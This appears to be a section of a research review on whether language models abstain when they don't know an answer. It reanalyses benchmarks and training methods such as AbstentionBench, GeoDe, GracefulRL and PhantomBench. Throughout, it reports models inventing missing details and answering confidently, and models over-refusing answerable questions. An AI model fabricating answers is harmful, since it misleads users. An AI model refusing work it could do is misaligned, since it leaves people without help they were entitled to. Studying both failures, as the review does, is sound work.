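The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by copying problems from existing tests and deleting everything before the final question. A word problem might then read only "How many apples are left?" A reply counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, points out the flaw in the question or answers only part of it. A small Llama model judges the replies, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

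The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Precision was generally high, so the models were not refusing everything. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

Two of the reasoning models have direct counterparts without reasoning training. One is s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and the other is a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason. Their recall was on average 24% lower than their counterparts' recall, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of reasoning training. The models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, sometimes after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Allowing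 them to reason for longer raised their accuracy but generally lowered their recall further.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models still fail to abstain when it isn't. Part of the problem therefore seems to be what training teaches a model to do with this information.

*AbstentionBench* provides some evidence about which part of post-training is responsible. The researchers tested Tülu 3, a model family whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Post-training as a whole improved recall for most kinds of question, but not for questions with missing context. The last stage, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can verify as correct, lowered recall, as expected from the argument about guessing incentives.

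The 24% is an average over only two pairs of models, and all the models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier. It also reflects incomplete questions more than gaps in knowledge. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reused the benchmark and classified 13 of its parts as missing context.

### Repeating the cutoff test in 2026

The test of events after the training cutoff is closer to a test of knowledge. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* repeats it with the same news quizzes that *DecodingTrust* used, but removes the multiple-choice options. The old questions are from 2023, and the new ones are from August to December 2025, after every model's training cutoff. The 15 models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Five are ordinary instruction-tuned models. The other ten learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning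 traces, reinforcement learning, or distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a stronger reasoning model.

The table gives percentages averaged over the models in each group. "Right" includes replies that contain the correct answer along with other words. The paper gives average refusal rates for the new questions, and the refusal averages it omits can be calculated from its results for individual models.

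| Training | Refused, 2023 | Refused, 2025 | Right, 2023 | Right, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 12.38 | 24.52 | 14.95 | 14.35 |
| Reasoning traces | 73.55 | 77.39 | 8.59 | 9.13 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.00 | 16.66 | 12.11 | 11.74 |
| Distillation | 5.04 | 8.15 | 13.49 | 14.56 |

The last two columns show that the instruction-tuned models got about 15% of the 2023 questions right and 14% of the 2025 questions (6.31% and 5.22% counting only exact matches). The date split therefore barely separates the questions these models can answer from those they can't, and a model that declined only what it couldn't answer would refuse about 85% of both sets. This undermines the paper's treatment of low refusal as correct for 2023 and high refusal as correct for 2025. It also undermines the resulting interpretation that the models trained on reasoning traces refuse almost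 by default, while the other two groups answer questions they should decline.

By that standard, refusing 74% of the 2023 questions is closer to the ideal than refusing 12%. Compared with their instruction-tuned counterparts, the three models trained on traces refused 63 percentage points more of the old questions and answered about 6 points fewer correctly. If nothing else changed, fewer than one in ten of the added refusals replaced a right answer. Refusing the same number of attempted questions at random would have lowered right answers by about 10 points, so the refusals were slightly selective.

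Some of these refusals may be failures to answer in the required form. None of the three models produced an exact match in either year, although the prompt asked for the exact answer and nothing else. In the paper's test of moral judgement, the smallest of these models "refused" all the long, harmless questions when it saw no examples, but only 0.2% after five solved examples. That looks more like a formatting failure than a decision to abstain. The two larger models still refused most of the questions even with examples, so format can't explain all the refusals.

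Comparing each model with its own instruction-tuned counterpart also changes the result for reinforcement learning. The 24.52% baseline averages all five instruction-tuned models, but the counterparts of the three models trained with reinforcement learning refused only 20.14% of the new questions. Refusals of new questions therefore fell by 3.5 points, to 16.66%, rather than by 7.9. Refusals of old questions fell more, from 15.63% to 7.00%, so the gap between new and old questions grew from 4.5 points to 9.7.

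That improvement comes mostly from the two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters. One refused 4.4% of the old questions and 23.9% of the new ones, while the other refused about 16% of each. In the third model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the difference in refusal rate between old and new questions shrank from 13.9 points to 2.2. The results from these three models vary too much to establish how reinforcement learning affects refusals in general.

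Every prompt states the date of the question, so a model could have used the date alone to tell the two years apart, but few did. As a binary score for separating the years, the instruction-tuned models' refusals have an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4 in the original test without an "I don't know" option.

The paper suggests that reasoning training does damage by moving a model's behaviour too far from where it started. It measures this drift as the KL divergence between a reasoning model's replies and its counterpart's. On the news questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on traces had a drift of 294, compared with 8 for reinforcement learning and 12 for distillation. Ordinary instruction tuning had moved the base model by 13. But the two models with little drift refused only about half as many new questions as their counterpart did, so refusals can fall sharply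 even when drift is small. The measure also adds up differences over every token, so it is larger for models that write long replies.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Reasoning training changes refusals as a side effect. Other researchers train for them directly, and many of their methods follow R-Tuning, introduced in 2023. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and check its answers.
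2. Keep the correct answer as the training target for each question it got right, and replace the target with "I don't know" for each one it got wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

Unlike the labels in SelfAware or AbstentionBench, these labels depend on the model, so the training is at least aimed at the limits of what that model knows. But one answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the model may have guessed correctly, or known the fact and still failed to give it.

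An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, try to remove these doubtful cases with a method called GeoDe. They first train a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict from the model's activations whether its answer will be right. If x is the list of activations at the last token, and the probe has learned weights w and a constant b, then

distance = (w · x + b) / |w|

The probe predicts a right answer when the distance is positive and a wrong one when it is negative. It is unreliable near zero, with an AUROC below 0.6 on the tenth of the questions closest to the boundary. GeoDe therefore applies the probe to the remaining trivia questions and keeps only the quarter with the largest distances in either direction, about 19,000 questions. It fine-tunes the model to answer those on the positive side and to write "I don't know" for those on the negative side. One version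 of GeoDe reads the activations at the end of the question, and another reads them at the end of the model's answer.

An and colleagues score the result with two F1 measures, one for answering questions the original model got right and one for declining those it got wrong, and combine them into a reliability score. The table gives this score for GeoDe's question version and two alternatives. Only the trivia questions resemble the training data.

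| Model | Method | Trivia | Google queries | Science | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
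| Qwen3, 8 billion | GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

On trivia, R-Tuning clearly beats a prompt that permits "I don't know". On Google queries, it does no better than the prompt for either model, so a lot of what the models learn from it may be specific to the training collection. GeoDe transfers somewhat better, but on Qwen it beats the prompt by only about 2 points on each of the other three sets.

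Discarding doubtful questions helps. On trivia with Qwen, training on the farthest quarter of questions gave a reliability of 77.6, compared with 73.2 for the nearest quarter. A stricter form of R-Tuning, which samples ten answers and keeps only questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong, reached 76.2. Most of GeoDe's gain is therefore available without a probe, but getting it this way takes more sampling.

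GeoDe may also discard the questions that most need attention. Cheang and colleagues found that when a model makes an error about a familiar subject, its activations are much like those behind correct answers. Questions that lead to such errors would probably lie near the probe's boundary, so GeoDe would leave them out of the training data. An and colleagues don't report how many of the discarded questions are of this kind.

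### The answers a model gives up

A single reliability score hides how many good answers the training costs. For another test, in which the model reads a passage that contains the answer, An and colleagues also publish the shares of right and wrong replies. These make it possible to work out the cost. The F1 for declining is

F1 = 2 × unknown questions refused / (all unknown questions + all refusals)

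Questions count as "unknown" here if the original model got them wrong even with the passage, and these made up 28.8% of the total. After training with the question version of GeoDe, the model refused 39.3% of all questions and had an F1 of 0.525. The F1 formula implies that it refused unknown questions equal to 17.9% of the total. The other 21.4% were questions it had previously answered correctly, so it refused 30% of all such questions.

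The table shows the same calculation for the other methods. Probe-Tuning is the same as GeoDe except that it doesn't discard questions near the boundary. The last column is a score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience does. The other figures are percentages.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | Score, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
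| Original model, always answers | 71.2 | 28.8 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Prompt only | 58.1 | 17.9 | 17 | 42 | 40 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 | 11.8 | 18 | 51 | 49 |
| Probe-Tuning, question | 67.3 | 13.0 | 11 | 40 | 54 |
| GeoDe, question | 51.5 | 9.2 | 30 | 62 | 42 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer | 54.8 | 11.9 | 24 | 57 | 43 |
| GeoDe, answer | 55.8 | 9.2 | 22 | 68 | 47 |

With the question version, discarding the doubtful examples mainly made the model more cautious. It refused 22 percentage points more of the unknown questions, but also 19 points more of the known ones. At a penalty of 1, it scored no better than if it had never learned to abstain. With the answer version, the model distinguished known from unknown questions better, because it refused more of the unknown ones and slightly fewer of the known ones.

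Even so, the simpler question-based Probe-Tuning is the better choice unless wrong answers are very harmful. GeoDe's answer version overtakes it only when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%.

The passages can also mislead the model. An and colleagues describe a question about who Anakin Skywalker was. The probe estimated a 98% chance that the model would answer correctly from the question alone, and 95% after a passage that named Darth Vader. After a second passage mentioned Jake Lloyd, an actor who had played the character, the estimate fell to 59%. This was still above the threshold for answering, and the model answered "Jake Lloyd".

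For trivia without passages, the published scores allow only an upper estimate of the share of known questions that Llama refused after training. That estimate is about 29% with GeoDe and about 34% with R-Tuning. The true shares are lower if training turned some right answers into wrong ones.

An and colleagues also tested three sets of unanswerable questions, none of which resembles the training data. These are the percentages refused:

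| Model | Method | Invented entities | False premises | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Prompt only | 78.4 | 49.8 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | R-Tuning | 98.3 | 91.8 | 98.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | GeoDe, question | 98.2 | 92.4 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Prompt only | 85.9 | 62.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | R-Tuning | 78.2 | 67.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | GeoDe, question | 94.5 | 67.6 | 88.3 |

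The training carries over to new kinds of question in one sense, since a model trained only on trivia now declines to discuss invented things. But the table leaves out answerable questions, so it can't show whether the model recognizes the questions it can't answer or is just more cautious overall. Llama's results on SimpleQA suggest a good deal of caution. The original model got 6.8% of those questions right, and the F1 scores imply that it refused more than 90% of them after either kind of training. Refusing every SimpleQA question would give an F1 of 96.5 for declining, slightly above R-Tuning's 96.1.

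How cautious a model becomes depends partly on the mix of training examples. When An and colleagues raised the share of answerable questions, right answers and hallucinations both increased. They conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate both excessive refusals and hallucinations.

### Paying a model to abstain

R-Tuning and GeoDe label each question before fine-tuning starts. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the outcomes of many attempts at a problem. Arora and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, c points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below c, which turns Kalai and colleagues' stated threshold into a training signal.

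The reward is correct in principle, but standard training methods often fail with it. Suppose a model solves 10% of its problems at first and c is 0.4. Abstaining earns more reward than trying on most problems, so training makes the model abstain more often. Once it nearly always abstains, it produces almost no right answers for training to reinforce. Arora and colleagues prove that the average training signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes dominant. A standard method with c at 0.4 left a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters abstaining on every training problem.

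Their alternative, GracefulRL, keeps the same order of preference but maximises a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − c) × log(chance of a right answer) + c × log(1 − chance of a wrong answer)

The first logarithm goes to negative infinity as the share of right answers approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. With this objective and the same c, the small model finished training with 21% right answers and 58% abstentions.

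GracefulRL avoids collapse partly by tolerating some attempts that are unlikely to succeed, which is a drawback of the change. Suppose the model would solve a problem in a fraction q of its attempts, with q below c, and can choose only how often to try. The formula is highest when the model tries in a fraction (1 − c) / (1 − q) of runs. With c at 0.8 and q at 0.2, it tries in a quarter of runs, so 5% of all runs are right and 20% are wrong. Under the original reward, the model would always abstain on this problem.

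Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each prompt ended with a sentence that matched the reward, from "always attempt an answer" at c = 0 to "avoid guessing" at c = 0.8, so one model could learn several levels of caution.

On AIME, a difficult school competition, the larger model's wrong answers fell from 79.1% of attempts at the boldest setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while its right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the boldest setting, so it lost at least 15% of its right answers. It would have lost most of them if it had refused the same share of problems at random. At the most cautious setting, at most two thirds of the answers it still gave were right, below the 80% that the reward requires.

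Mathematics may suit this training unusually well because a mistake can lead to a visible contradiction in the working, whereas a false birthday contains no such contradiction. In one published example, about marbles in an urn, the model derived a fraction for a quantity that had to be a whole number, failed to find the mistake and wrote "I don't know".

Arora and colleagues also ran the larger model on 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench* to see whether the behaviour carries over outside mathematics. Its average F1 for abstaining rose from 0.472 with a fairly optimistic prompt to 0.677 with the most cautious one, so the instructions still changed its behaviour. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen3 of the same size scored 0.590. The lead over that model is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 45% of the questions were unanswerable, and refusing every question would give an F1 of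 about 0.62 on the pooled set, also above 0.590.

The comparison also favored the trained model because its prompts included the option to write "I don't know" and an instruction to avoid guessing, while the ordinary model was tested with the benchmark's standard procedure. The Meta researchers had already found that a carefully written system prompt raises abstention without training. The benchmark's labels put the trained model at a disadvantage, however, because they count declining an answerable problem as a mistake even when the problem is too hard for a 4-billion-parameter model. Arora and colleagues point this out but do not report how many answerable questions the model refused, or how many of those it could have answered.

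## 2026: invented concepts, and boundaries drawn separately for each model

A model can't have learned facts about something a tester has just made up. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 names of things that don't exist and tested 23 models with them, six on the full collection.

*ALCUNA* (Yin, Huang and Wan, 2023) had already built invented concepts from real ones. It mixed the attributes of real organisms to create 3,554 artificial ones and blended their names, so "alcuna" comes from "alpaca" and "vicuna". Its prompts supplied the invented facts, and its 84,351 questions tested whether a model could use them. ChatGPT got up to 82% of the simplest questions right, and at most 42% of those that required combining a new fact with one it had already learned. In contrast, PhantomBench supplies no facts, so the right response is to abstain.

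### Making up a name

PhantomBench has 36,901 terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 entities such as festivals, elections, accidents and books. To make a term, a program can blend two real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule", into "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term, so that "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". Some replacements are ordinary words, which gives terms like "levamisole dermatitis". For entities, the program takes a word sequence that many real names share, such as "Methods in", and attaches a rarer one to get a supposed conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

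Some of these names could happen to be real. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded any that appeared there. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search to check a sample of 2,260 remaining names, and it classified 4.6% as real. Excluding those changed no result by more than 1.2 percentage points.

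The measure is simple because there are no correct facts to compare with:

hallucination rate = responses that do not abstain / all responses

Abstention includes expressing doubt, asking for context, and suggesting that the user meant something else. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the responses, and it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. For some names, the scoring rule penalizes reasonable answers. Levamisole is a real drug, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase "levamisole dermatitis" could sensibly explain it as skin inflammation caused by the drug. PhantomBench counts that explanation as a hallucination unless it expresses enough doubt.

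### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

Each name appears in several questions. One asks directly whether the thing exists, and the others take its existence for granted. These are the hallucination rates, in percent, on a subset of 1,060 invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.32 | 41.60 | 14.06 | 27.08 |
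| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.45 | 40.47 | 22.26 | 30.66 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 4.91 | 9.06 | 3.87 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14.34 | 26.42 | 0.94 | 3.58 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 33.30 | 87.26 | 69.25 | 85.28 |

When asked directly whether a term existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always denied or doubted it, but when asked what the same terms meant, it explained about four in ten of them. On the full benchmark, the six models averaged 16.2% on existence questions and 33.4% on meaning questions. If a model has an internal signal for unfamiliar names, like the one Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, the wording of the question seems to affect whether the model acts on it.

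Jung and Gonen attribute the difference to the user's presumption that the thing exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because a user who asks about a date presumes this just as firmly, yet Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on only 14% of the date questions, and Llama did far better on them than on the direct question. The kind of answer must matter too. A model can assemble a meaning from the parts of a name, but nothing in "myelopathy carcinomas" suggests a year. Jung and Gonen also propose that questions with fewer acceptable answers are harder to bluff. Consistent with this, models did badly on questions about a term's etymology and uses, which are as open-ended as questions about its meaning.

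Asking directly whether a concept exists also hints that it may not, since people seldom ask this about familiar things. Someone who has misremembered a technical term is more likely to ask what it means, so questions about meaning are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models did not always abstain more. The table averages the hallucination rates, in percent, over the four kinds of question.

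| Model | Invented terms | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 7.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 9.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 22.3 | 21.0 |

In the Qwen family, the rate fell steadily as model size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply above that size. The two Llama models come from different releases, so the difference between them may be due more to post-training than to size.

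Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models hallucinate more, in line with *AbstentionBench*. Their evidence is weaker because they did not compare the reasoning models with versions of the same models that lack reasoning training. The worst model in their first table, Gemma 3, is not a reasoning model. They also found that GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, but at the medium setting it often ran out of space before answering, and the rates exclude unfinished responses. On questions about where a term originated, it finished only 25% of the time and hallucinated in 44% of those finished responses. The rate across all the origin questions could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 86%, so the 44% can't be compared with the 73% at the low setting. The improvement on questions about meaning is more certain, because the rate fell from 55% to 41% and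 would still have fallen slightly if every unfinished response had ended in a hallucination.

Specialist models might be expected to recognise a fake term in their own field. The results were mixed:

| Field | General model | Rate | Specialist | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 90% | MedGemma | 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 67% | BioMistral | 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 64% | SaulLM | 90% |

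MedGemma explains far fewer invented medical terms than its general counterpart, but still explains nearly half of them. SaulLM, the law model, explains nine in ten invented legal terms. Jung and Gonen did not test the specialist models on real terms, so MedGemma's lower rate could mean that it can distinguish real medical terms from invented ones or that it is less likely to explain any medical term.

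### Invented things and rare ones

People rarely ask chatbots about invented concepts such as "entermolecule", so PhantomBench matters most if it predicts how models behave on real concepts they barely know. Jung and Gonen therefore added rare concepts, which occur at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which occur at least 500 times. They calculated abstention rates for all 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two kinds of name. Across these, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with the rate on rare concepts but only 0.306 with the rate on common ones.

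When models abstained on invented and rare concepts, they mostly used the same mixture for both of admitting ignorance, offering alternatives and guessing from the parts of the name. When they abstained on common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed and said the question did not apply to it.

The correlation makes invented concepts a reasonable stand-in for rare ones when comparing models, but it doesn't show that models abstain equally often on both. Suppose one model abstains on 90% of invented concepts and 60% of rare ones, and another on 70% and 40%. The rates are perfectly correlated, but each model's rate on invented concepts is 30 percentage points higher than its rate on rare ones. Fan and colleagues found that models declined fabricated items more readily than obscure real ones. A model's answer about a rare concept may also be correct, so its abstention rate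 on rare concepts doesn't give its hallucination rate.

Of the six models tested on the full PhantomBench benchmark, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 abstained most on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Most of the models abstained more on invented concepts than on common real ones, but some of the best scores probably come from a general tendency to decline to answer.

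A model can hallucinate even when it abstains. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining responses and found false claims about related things in 11 of them. In one response that PhantomBench counts as a success, Qwen 3 correctly said it knew of no "Delta Air train crash", an invented event, but then added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

### Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions

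PhantomBench's main score covers only questions that a model should decline. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, combined 960 answerable questions from public collections with 240 that have no supported answer, and scored both together. They made the unanswerable ones in three ways:

- An invented person, work or record, as in a question about who created the mural "Northern Survey" for the Alderport civic hall.
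- Plausible elements in an unsupported combination, as in a question about who received the Valewick Medal for the radio series "Hollow Protocol".
- A missing detail, as in a question about which of two identical folders someone moved.

A model must choose between answering, abstaining for lack of knowledge, and refusing on policy grounds. The last option turned out to be useful, because the smallest Qwen 2.5 model in the test called 67% of its responses policy refusals, even though the questions were harmless. The main score is

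reliability = (right answers + abstentions on unanswerable questions) / all questions

The table shows results for five of the nine models on the 1,080 test questions, 867 of which are answerable. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are calculated from the published results using AA-Omniscience's rule of subtracting a point for every wrong answer.

| Model | Right, of answerable | Abstained, of answerable | Abstained, of unanswerable | Reliability | Net score |
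|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.3 | 5.7 | 92.5 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, 24 billion | 44.2 | 3.6 | 93.9 | 54.0 | −8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100 | 47.2 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.7 | 32.9 | 80.8 | 38.2 | −13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.4 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 35.5 | −31 |

Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, so it would have ranked first on a test containing only those. It also abstained on 36% of the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues call these abstentions unnecessary, but they label the same questions answerable for every model, whether or not that model knows the answers. Qwen3-8B got only 54% of its attempted answers right, so it may well have been wrong about many of the questions it declined. Running it again without the option to abstain would test this, but Meng and colleagues did so for only three other models.

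The reliability score encourages guessing for much the same reason as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised. On an answerable question, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability q that a question is unanswerable, and a probability p that its answer would be right if the question is answerable. Answering earns (1 − q) × p on average and abstaining earns q, so the model should answer when

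p > q / (1 − q)

About a fifth of the questions are unanswerable, so a model that can't identify them should answer whenever its chance of getting an answerable question right is above 25%. A model that can identify them should guess at all the others. A penalty for wrong answers moves Qwen3-8B from third place to first.

Recognising the unanswerable questions may not require any knowledge of the subject. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on patterns of letters and words in the 120 development questions. On the test questions, it separated unanswerable from answerable with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" predicted an unanswerable question. Seo and colleagues had warned about this shortcut, and Meng and colleagues accordingly say that a high abstention rate on these questions doesn't prove self-knowledge.

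For one model, Llama, shortening the instructions raised abstentions on unanswerable questions from 11% to 73%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by only 4 points. Llama could evidently recognize many of the unanswerable questions but rarely abstained on them under the standard prompt.

### A faulty question or a gap in knowledge

A chatbot that can't answer a question should ask the user if the question lacks a detail, and should search or use a tool if the question is fine but the model lacks the fact. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell these cases apart. Its benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions. The faulty ones include SelfAware's unanswerable questions and mathematics problems with a missing premise. The answerable ones are olympiad mathematics problems and hard questions that normally require web searches.

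A model can answer a question, reply "data uncertain" if the question is flawed, or reply "model uncertain" if the question is beyond it. A sound question counts as beyond a model if that model fails to answer it correctly. The boundary therefore differs from model to model, and nobody labels these questions in advance.

The benchmark gives an F1 for each label, after rescaling so that faulty questions and failed sound questions have equal weight:

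| Model | Faulty, knowledge | Own limits, knowledge | Faulty, mathematics | Own limits, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at spotting faulty questions and much worse at admitting their own limits. The first half of this is doubtful. A program that replied "data uncertain" to everything would catch all the faulty questions with a precision of 50%, for an F1 of

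2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

The table's scores for faulty knowledge questions are all 1 to 8 points above this. Qwen3-8B's 69.8 could come largely from calling a question faulty whenever the model couldn't answer it.

The researchers found examples of models confusing their own limitations with flaws in the question. One question asks which phrase someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't answer it tended to call the question vague. Models also made the opposite mistake. In a problem about two chocolate makers that never states how much either one produces, they introduced symbols for the missing quantities, then attributed their failure to find the values to their own limitations.

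The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B never correctly used "model uncertain" on a mathematics problem, while the ordinary version scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training teaches a model to expect every problem to have a solution. Reasoning does not always have this effect, since Qwen3-8B's score for recognizing its own limits on knowledge questions rose from 4.0 to 35.6 when it reasoned.

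UA-Bench draws the boundary in a way that can reward overcaution. Its definitions imply that declining a sound question counts as failing it, so a model that replies "model uncertain" to a question it could have answered gets credit for recognising a limit. Models did decline questions they could have answered, since they got more of the knowledge questions right when the prompt made them answer. The published accuracy figures reveal this overcaution, but the F1 scores don't.

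Training can make models better at identifying why they can't answer a question. Ren and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems to make them either too hard or incomplete, and rewarded models for naming the right reason. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's score for recognising its own limits rose from 23.3 to 53.5 in mathematics, and from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge questions, which were not in the training. Reinforcement learning on ordinary, solvable problems instead cut the same model's score for spotting faulty mathematics problems from 68.6 to 21.4.

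### An automatic search for the boundary

All these tests start with a fixed list of questions. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, have a program look for questions that suit the model being tested. One language model writes a question, the target model answers, and the program calculates the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain the target was about its words. Reinforcement learning rewards the questioner for changes in entropy:

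reward = | entropy of the previous answer − entropy of this answer |

The idea is that entropy should change sharply at the edge of what the target knows. Across more than 2,000 answers, the entropy values formed two groups. Wang and Lu treat questions with an entropy of 40 or less as within the target's knowledge, and those with 170 or more as beyond it. Only about 20% fell in between.

Their published examples suggest that the two groups differ in something else:

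| Counted as known | Entropy | Counted as unknown | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War? | 26.63 | Are there limits to human creativity? | 211.29 |
| Which Enlightenment thinker was against the separation of powers? | 27.84 | What challenges might future telemedicine face? | 205.71 |

The questions on the left can be answered with a name, while those on the right call for an essay. Even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy of one prediction can't exceed about 17 bits, so values near 200 must be sums over many tokens. A long answer will therefore tend to score high even if the model is well informed. The question about creativity is also unsettled for everyone, so it doesn't measure this model's ignorance in particular.

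Low entropy doesn't establish knowledge either. Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended with different treaties, so the question about the treaty is faulty, and the method would count a confident wrong answer as known. Wang and Lu report that entropy beat seven other confidence measures on three collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. One of these, SelfAware, has many open-ended questions among its unanswerable ones. A search that adapts to each model is still a good idea, but it needs short factual questions with checkable answers.

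### Whether repeated correct answers mean a fact is known

The usual way to draw a boundary for one model is to ask it each question several times and count the right answers. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* does this with 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each written as a question in Arabic and another in English. Five models answered every question eight times. A fact counts as known if at least 75% of the valid answers are right, as weak if at least 25% are, and otherwise as unknown.

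When the researchers repeated the test on about 5,000 facts with Gemma-4-12B, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known ones stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. Some instability is unavoidable near the thresholds. If a model gets a fact right 70% of the time, it has about a 55% chance of giving at least six right answers in eight, so the fact can be labeled known in one test and weak in the next. Automatic grading adds an error of 5% to 13%, mostly by rejecting right answers.

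Separate labels for each model matter more for known facts than for unknown ones. Of the facts unknown to at least one of two model families, 75% to 91% were unknown to both. For known facts, the equivalent overlap was 16% to 61%. A tester could therefore use one model's list of unknown facts to test another, and 76% to 99% of the labels would be right. Much of this accuracy is due to how obscure the facts are, though, since a list of facts chosen at random would be only 4 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

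These labels are fairly stable, but a model can also give the same right answer repeatedly without having learned it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates confident answers that come from recall from those that rest on rules of thumb. *NanoKnow* (2026) checks more directly, sorting questions by whether the training corpus of the small models it studies supports the answer. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) use OLMo 2, whose training text is public, and compare multiple-choice questions based on that text with questions about events after the model's release. They removed a question about later events if any of three OLMo models had answered it correctly without being given options, even once in 11 tries.

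With the options restored, the largest model still got 44% of the remaining questions right. When asked the same question repeatedly, it gave its most common choice about 79% of the time. So its choices were fairly consistent even for events it could not have read about, and some were consistently right. Written answers would reduce this problem, as they did with the news quizzes.

Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers, and report that these judgements fall to about chance on unseen material. The largest model's judgements were correct 80% to 84% of the time on training material and 53% to 55% on later events. Approving every answer would have been correct 80% to 83% of the time on training material and 44% on later events, because that is how often the answers were right. The self-checks therefore added almost nothing on training material and about 10 points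 on later events. The smallest model's judgements were correct less often on training material (28% to 34%) than on later events (61% to 66%), close to what it would get by rejecting every answer. Most of the apparent collapse comes from a model's tendency to approve or reject answers regardless of the material.

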